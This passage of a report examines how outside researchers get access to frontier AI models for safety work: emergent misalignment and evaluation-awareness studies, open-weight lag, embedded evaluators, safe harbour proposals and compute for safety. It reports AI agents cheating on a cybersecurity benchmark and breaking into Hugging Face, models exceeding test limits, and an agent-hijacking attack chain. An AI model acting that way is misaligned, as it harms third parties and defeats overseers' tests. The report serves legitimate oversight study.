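The size at which the effect appears also depends on the training data. One study that trained models on bad medical advice instead of insecure code found misaligned answers about 42% of the time in a model with 32 billion parameters, and between 0% and 9% of the time in models with 8 billion. Turner and colleagues got the effect in a model with half a billion parameters. A different experiment may therefore produce the effect in a small model that showed none.

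The evidence on evaluation awareness is less consistent. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness changes predictably with model size. If that were right, researchers could measure it in small models and forecast it in larger ones. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested this on 11 models from three families and found no such rule. In two of the families, the internal signs of awareness either rose and fell as size increased or weakened in larger models.

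The two studies used different models, which might explain the disagreement. The earlier one left out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous, possibly because the models had seen the test questions during training. Qwen 2.5 is one of the two families that did not follow the rule in the later study, which looked for signs of such memorisation and found none. That makes the exclusion harder to justify. The later study also found that a model's internal representations can differ from its behaviour, and that the relationship between them varies across families. For now, small models are not a reliable basis for forecasting evaluation awareness in a frontier model.

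A difference in training method, as well as in model size, can stop a result from carrying over. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they changed every parameter.

A remedy can also work in one setting and fail in another. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the misaligned pattern while training it on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, and it rose in all three repetitions. A similar approach had reduced misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code. If a remedy can backfire on the same family of models when the training data changes, a result from one company's frontier model might not hold for another company's. Using the most capable model removes only the doubt about whether a result holds at that level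 of capability.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

How well open-weight models can replace closed ones depends partly on how far behind they are. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it estimated a gap of about three months, so the gap may have grown slightly.

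The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It was about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as a closed model released four months before it. The gap was nearly seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

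A lag of four to seven months is short compared with the time it takes to plan, run and publish a study, so many outside papers would be about an older model anyway. Open-weight models are also good enough for some research on dangerous abilities. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on unpatched versions, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

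But these estimates probably understate how far ahead the developers' own researchers are. They compare released models, and a company's staff may use a new model for weeks or months before anyone else. Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. If the makers of open-weight models do this more, their models will look closer to the frontier than they are.

Average lags can also hide sudden jumps. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities when it appeared in April 2026. AISI counts that model and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it has seen, and warns that GLM-5.2's results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. This is the best recent support for the first premise, because for a time people who wanted to know what such a model could do, or whether safeguards would hold against it,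 had no open-weight substitute.

An open-weight model with the same capability score can still be a poor substitute, because the score doesn't measure how a model behaves. Two models can be equally good at mathematics and coding after very different safety training. Some developers also train their models partly on the outputs of closed ones, which is called distillation. A model distilled from Claude might refuse requests the way Claude does but have learned to do so differently, so a study of why it refuses could give the wrong answer about Claude.

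### When is a frontier model necessary?

A frontier model is necessary in two situations: when the claim is about that particular model, and when no weaker model available to researchers shows the behaviour often enough to study.

Testing a model before its release, studying a company's users and tracing the rise in evaluation awareness during OpenAI's training run all require access to a particular company's model or data. Better open-weight models won't help, because they are different models with different histories. Outsiders often need only modest compute for the analysis, but they lack permission to see the snapshots, the full reasoning or the usage records.

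The new cyber abilities of April 2026 belong to the second situation, which is usually temporary because outsiders can study an ability with full access to the weights once an open-weight model reaches the same level. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait half a year to find out whether its safeguards work, so the most urgent research on new abilities has to use the frontier model.

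Establishing that weaker models don't show a behaviour takes some care. If a model gives 800 answers and none is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 800, or 0.4%. Other training data or a larger open-weight model may also bring out the behaviour, as both did for emergent misalignment.

Most work on mechanisms and methods falls outside both situations. Researchers can develop an auditing tool on Llama or trace emergent misalignment in Qwen, where they can inspect the model's internals and repeat the experiment as often as they like. They eventually need to check the result on a frontier model, because the evidence on whether findings transfer is mixed, but the check can be much smaller than the original research. For emergent misalignment, it takes 6,000 training examples, a few hundred answers, and the developer's permission to fine-tune its newest model.

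## Who outside the companies can study frontier models?

Anyone with an account can send questions to most frontier models, but only people the developer has chosen can study them in much more depth. More computing power doesn't change that. A university with 100,000 H100s could train its own model, but it still couldn't examine the inside of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI keeps the weights private.

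A hundred groups could study the same model at once, whereas a chip that one group is using is unavailable to everyone else. Access to models is therefore scarce mostly because developers decide to limit it. Access is also less secure than GPUs a university has bought, because a developer can withdraw it overnight.

### Levels of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted the kinds of access that safety research relies on and interviewed researchers about what they needed. Too little access often limited their work, but what they lacked varied a lot between research areas. The main kinds are these:

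| Access | What the researcher can do | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Send prompts and read answers | Tests of behaviour and of safeguards |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to produce each token | Measurement of rare answers and of confidence |
| Full written reasoning | Read reasoning that customers don't see | Checks on whether the model noticed a test |
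| Fine-tuning service | Train the model further without seeing its weights | Studies of how training changes behaviour, such as emergent misalignment |
| Weights (white-box) | Inspect and alter the network | Interpretability and stronger attacks |
| Training records ("outside-the-box") | Read code, data, logs and internal test results | Finding out when and why a behaviour arose |

These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked from least to most, because each can include something another lacks. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data, while a visitor to a company might read its training logs without having access to the weights.

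Output probabilities matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 100,000 attempts. A researcher who sees only text needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it. A researcher who sees every probability needs one query. For a longer answer, the probability is a product over its tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

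If each of an answer's 20 tokens has a 50% chance, the answer appears about once in a million attempts. Sampling would almost never produce it, but multiplying the 20 token probabilities gives its probability directly. A service that reports only the few most likely tokens leaves out the rare ones.

A researcher who has the weights can run the backward pass on the prompt instead of the parameters. This estimates how swapping each word would change the chance of a harmful answer, so finding an attack takes much less guesswork. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access allows far more scrutiny for this reason, and that auditors also need a developer's records to know where to look. The black-box team in Anthropic's auditing game failed, which fits this argument, though only four teams took part.

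Black-box access still has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system instead of a description. An auditor can repeat a query as often as necessary, doesn't need to understand the model's design, and creates less risk than someone who holds the weights.

### Customers and partners

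Most outside researchers use frontier models as ordinary customers. They pay by the token and accept terms of use that typically forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which some safety tests require. Developers also run programmes that give researchers free credits. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000, but by August 2026 its own median researcher was using more than that in agent computing every two days. Credits allow researchers to run more prompts but don't usually give them access to the weights or the hidden reasoning.

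For some of the newest models, developers restrict even ordinary use. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI limits the full cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, Axios reported in September 2026. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the same month, with restricted initial access. Such limits make sense if a model can help people attack real networks, but they leave most researchers relying on the developer's account of what the full version can do. These researchers can test whether the public version refuses dangerous requests, but not how well the safeguards on the restricted version work.

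*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns that the gap between employees' and outsiders' access may grow. Its main concern is labour, since outsiders with the same models as employees could direct billions of dollars' worth of AI work towards safety. On this view, outsiders who get access late can neither study the newest model nor use it as a research assistant while they wait.

A few organisations get more access through private agreements. One is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw reasoning and test both a "railfree" version and the final one. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given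 access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one case. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, to learn how the system worked. It later found two security flaws in the released product that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

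*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access at the developer's discretion as the usual arrangement for outsiders, and cites the government institutes, METR and Apollo Research as examples of deeper access. Some partnerships are hard to judge from outside. Google DeepMind, for instance, often mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors.

### Embedded evaluators

Even investigators with access to a company may lack the time to use it properly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site in total and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents.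 One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Several AI companies have made voluntary promises to work with outside evaluators. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators among the company's staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access" as well. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

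Anthropic announced the first large arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares four of the arrangements, using Reuters' report, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

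| Evaluator and company | Task | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
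| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls; four months | Agreed models, periods and staff | Own conclusions; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on further requests | Own report; redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings.

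Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, that OpenAI had to approve those employees first, and that none of the assessors could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

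*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms for disclosing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding, but they also give the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

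OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can still withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and an outsider may struggle to tell the real reason.

A more basic gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. This matters because a company can have excellent tests and still release a model that failed them. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover Anthropic's own practices.

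It is too early to judge the results. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so its report can't appear before 2027. METR has already published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, also spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

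### Who gets chosen

Even among outsiders, deep access is concentrated in a few organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have together named six, none of which is a university, and METR works with both companies. A PhD student with a good idea for an experiment has no obvious place in these programmes, even if the experiment needs only a few hours with the right model.

Being chosen once probably makes an evaluator more likely to be chosen again, because it learns how the company's systems work, builds a reputation and develops the security procedures that developers expect. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly eight times what the median American computing department in the Taulbee Survey spends on outside-funded research in a year. The comparison is loose because the commitments may cover several years. As with compute, data from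 one point in time can't establish cumulative advantage, and the group of evaluators was growing in late 2026.

Anthropic has published criteria for choosing its evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, evaluators need deep expertise and must be independent of the company, with no shares in it or financial dependence on it. They should also have access to training and safeguards and be free to publish.

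Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is a poor fit for the independence requirement. Anthropic will pay for its work, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

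Some non-profits refuse payment. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. But these groups still depend on the companies for access, and for an organisation that exists to examine frontier models, losing access could be worse than losing a fee.

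METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Despite this criticism, Anthropic still chose METR for its deepest level of access. This is only one case, and it would be hard to tell if evaluators had softened their reports to stay on good terms with a company.

Employees can also lose their jobs in disputes about outside access. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and a formal right to interview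 staff is less useful if they are afraid to talk.

### When a model disappears

Once a developer withdraws a closed model, other researchers can't repeat experiments on it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a coding model that about a hundred papers had used. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers keep using Codex through its access programme, but their access still depended on the company's decision.

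A newer model is a poor replacement for the one used in the original study, because a different result could mean either that the first team made a mistake or that the two models behave differently. Even a model that keeps its name can change when its developer updates it or adds a filter. With open weights, a researcher can store the exact file and run the same test ten years later.

Studies of internal models are even harder to replicate. Transluce will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee may act on those results, but other researchers can't check them or build on them.

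### Reasons for restricting access

Developers have serious reasons to limit access, most obviously the risk of misuse. To measure a dangerous ability, an evaluator may need a model without its safeguards, the version criminals would most want to steal. Tests can also go wrong. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Some cyber tests deliberately lower safeguards, so a mistake in the set-up can affect real systems.

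Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two incidents of its own in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for public models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts confidential information into six levels to limit leaks (METR, 2026), but each additional organisation with deep access is another place that a developer can't fully protect.

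Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety information. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because an evaluator may work with several competing developers. But some of what a company considers secret, such as how it rewards a model during training, may explain a dangerous behaviour.

Cost seems less important at the current scale. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing and providing devices and desks, but a few visiting teams cost very little compared with the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026. Staff time may be scarcer than money, because employees have to answer questions, review redactions and supervise the work. Serving thousands of researchers this way would be expensive.

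Critics accept most of these risks but doubt that they require such narrow access. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal protections, which could include letting auditors work on the developer's premises or experiment on a model without being able to copy its weights. Keeping outsiders out also doesn't prevent accidents within the companies. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own test.

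The difference between the two companies also suggests that the limits are partly a choice. Anthropic has many of the same secrets as OpenAI, but it gave METR broader access and no longer claims a veto over METR's findings. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations.

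### A safe harbour for everyone else

Embedded teams don't help the much larger group of researchers whom no company has invited. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms of use discourage good-faith testing, because researchers fear that a developer will close their accounts or sue them. The paper proposes a safe harbour for these researchers.

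Under the legal part of the proposal, developers would promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and disclose flaws responsibly. Under the technical part, they would promise not to suspend those people's accounts. To keep companies from picking their own critics, outside bodies such as universities could vet the researchers, or researchers could appeal suspensions through an independent process.

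A safe harbour could also protect criminals who claim to be researchers, and closing accounts is one of a developer's main defences against misuse. Vetting reduces that problem but brings back some of the selection that the proposal is meant to avoid. A safe harbour also wouldn't give anyone the weights or training records. It would make black-box testing safer for the people who do it, a modest goal that developers could meet at little cost.

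In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, largely because it thought the obstacles came from the companies' control over their services, which an exemption would not change. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in AI models and a shared system for sending the reports to every affected developer, since a weakness in one model may exist in others.

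### Legal duties

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to turning parts of this proposal into a formal commitment. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator after an early search.

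Signatories to the code also agree that, after a model is released, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning that either version produces. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on security and responsible disclosure, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These commitments amount to a partial safe harbour. But the code leaves open what counts as "adequate" or "appropriate" access, so developers keep a lot of discretion unless regulators define those terms.

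American rules began with disclosure requirements. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, large frontier developers have to report how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to use any. Illinois and California added audit laws in 2026. An audit requirement can give an auditor access to records that a company would rather not share, but its value depends on who selects and pays the auditor and how much of the report becomes public. It does little for independent researchers unless it also gives people other than the auditor a right to test the model.

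## Is safety research concentrated in the same companies?

The evidence suggests that universities publish more AI safety papers than the leading AI companies, but a few companies receive far more citations. Only the companies can do research that needs their training runs, unreleased models or user records.

### Papers and citations

The main comparison comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They then used a language model to identify the papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and harms after a model's release.

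The universities published 795 of these papers and the companies 383, so about two-thirds were academic. Fractional counting barely changes the split, giving universities roughly 430 safety papers (about 12% of their 3,578 papers) and companies roughly 240 (about 16% of 1,527). Google DeepMind still published more safety papers than any single university.

The universities' true share must be higher, because the sample includes most of the leading American developers but only six of the thousands of universities that publish AI research. It also leaves out non-profits and government institutes. The sample doesn't include papers from Meta's website, which lowers the companies' count, but probably not by enough to matter. A fairer test would count safety papers from every institution each year, which would also show whether the companies' share is rising.

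Citations are much more concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. For generative AI research as a whole, company papers averaged 78 citations and academic papers averaged 22. After adjustment for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times an academic paper's odds of being among the most cited 1%.

A few famous papers can dominate such citation totals and the rankings based on them. Strauss and colleagues mention in a footnote that their data seem to lack OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Their total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research is only 17,709 citations. The omission means they understate the companies' lead.

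That paper also shows why citations are a poor measure of influence on safety. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Researchers first developed RLHF for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, and many people presumably cite the paper for that reason.

### What the companies publish

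*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It identifies 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigns each to the category that fits best.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
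| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Models given a fault on purpose so that people can study it | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The sample includes no universities, so these figures don't show what share of the field's safety research the companies do. They also leave out unpublished work. There may be a lot of it, because companies have commercial reasons to hold back results and a paper on defences can teach attackers how to get round them.

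The list does show that companies publish a lot of work that outsiders could also do. Interpretability was the second-largest topic, and Delaney and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the largest models. They suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to it.

They also expected companies to have little reason to do more work on deliberately faulty models, interacting systems or safety by design. This looks wrong in hindsight for faulty models, since Anthropic trained one with a hidden objective for its 2025 auditing game. The topics companies publish on at one point in time are therefore a weak guide to the topics they will leave to others.

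### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Safety researchers can be short of compute even at a company with a huge number of chips. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six unnamed people who said that the team, which had about 25 members by the end, never got close to that share. They said that it received much less through the normal quarterly budget and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team estimated its actual share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to a later New Yorker report that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said that most of it was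 on the oldest cluster. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

Most of these sources are anonymous, and the two groups may overlap. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". The team probably got far less than it expected.

It is harder to say how far OpenAI fell short of its promise, because nobody agreed on how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI has since described the pledge as covering safety work across the company, which would make it easier to keep.

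The pledge also covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so even if fully honoured, it would soon have become a small part of the company's compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2023 equalled about 20,600 H100s, or 1.2% of what it had at the end of 2025. The true figure could be higher, because "secured" may have included chips on order.

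### A different 20%

In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of powerful models, which adds about 20% to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the expansion to the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

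Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is added to the compute used to run the monitored models and varies with the workload, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's total compute spent on safety. Detectors that use little compute check a model's internal activity token by token and pass suspicious cases to AI agents. If OpenAI monitored half of its computing this way, the checks would take about 9% of the new total. The 20% also covers only the compute used to run models more safely, not what researchers get to develop better methods.

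No leading developer seems to publish how much of its compute goes to safety research. The figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because a company could count RLHF as safety research or as product development. Staff numbers are hardly more informative. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She calls the estimate rough, and a small team can use a lot of compute, especially if AI agents do much of its work.

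### Automated safety researchers

AI agents could make safety research depend more on compute by replacing some of the human labour. The best test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley.

They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a GPU with more memory than the H100. After seeing the score, it tried again, and could keep doing so for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that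 used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of one gap and 16% of the other gives √(0.64 × 0.16), or 32%, while the ordinary average would be 40%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

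For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In later runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably inflated it. Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and resources, might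 have done better than this group.

In a second experiment, 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On problems with a clear score, rapid trial and error seems to matter more than a good starting idea, which favours whoever can afford the most trials.

### Can universities afford it?

This experiment was not very expensive. Training the study's 1,601 methods took about 800 GPU-hours, at half an hour each, so four H200s could finish the training in eight or nine days. Claude cost about $4 per agent-hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour. The code and benchmarks are public, and many university groups could run the experiment, although scoring takes additional compute and a typical academic's older GPUs would be slower.

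Harder failures could change this, since some may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took eight GPUs two days, 150 trials would need 57,600 GPU-hours. That would take an academic with four GPUs 600 days, but it equals only about four minutes of the compute OpenAI had for research and development in 2025. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment could fall behind capability because capability research gets feedback more easily.

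They also did one experiment that outsiders couldn't repeat with any number of GPUs, because it used an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic has. This version had not yet had most of its alignment training, and Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for it. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet was optimising for this audit, so the result may not extend to other failures.

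Many safety problems have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on problems that are hard to judge could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company might then be confident that a model is safe when it isn't. More GPUs won't help much if nobody can tell which results are right, so careful human judgement could remain scarcer than computing power.

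For now, compute is becoming more important mainly for safety research that a computer can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Such a system would give the largest developers enormous capacity for safety work, but the Superalignment team's experience is a reason to doubt that they would use it for safety.

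### How independent are outside groups?

People outside AI companies already do important safety research without frontier-scale compute, as the work on emergent misalignment in open-weight models shows. But many of them rely on those companies for money, models or jobs.

The Alignment Project, a research fund created by AISI, is an example of shared funding. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million in February 2026, bringing the total to more than £27 million (about $34 million), according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI therefore provided about a fifth of the money, but says it has no influence over which projects get funded. That strongly protects individual researchers, although the fund as a whole might still hesitate to upset a major donor.

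Its grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million and sometimes include access to compute. A group that spent £1 million entirely on renting H100s at $3 an hour each could run about 48 of them for a year. That would give most academic laboratories far more compute than they have now, but it would not pay for research at the scale of a frontier training run.

The OpenAI Foundation has much more money and less independence. The non-profit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to Berkeley for alignment research and $1 million to an AI safety fund, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2026 it planned to give at least $1 billion, though much of that would go to health and other causes. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the foundation controls OpenAI. Its 26% stake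 in the company was worth about $130 billion, so it would lose a lot of money if research it funded showed that OpenAI's products were unsafe and investors reacted.

A research group that refuses company money, as METR does, still depends on company models. The automated researchers trained open-weight models but themselves ran on Claude, so anyone who copies the set-up needs access to Claude or another capable agent.

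Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by universities and the companies they studied, but note that researchers constantly change jobs between the two. The automated researcher study's first author was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and gave a New York University email address. Counts by affiliation can't show how such a position affects someone's choice of research. OpenAI recognises the problem to some extent, since its rules for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

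Some funding is independent of AI companies. Three charitable foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, supported the Strauss study, which is quite critical of those companies. Nobody seems to have added up how much of outside safety groups' funding, computing credits and staff comes from the companies, so we don't know whether such independence is common.

### The value and cost of working inside

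Safety researchers inside a company can test a method on a model the company is about to release, and the company can start using the method immediately. An outside group might find an equally good method and never learn whether it works on that model.

Company researchers can be critical, too. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI published this on the same day as its figures on how heavily its researchers were using AI agents. A chief scientist can probably speak more freely than a junior employee whose next project needs GPUs.

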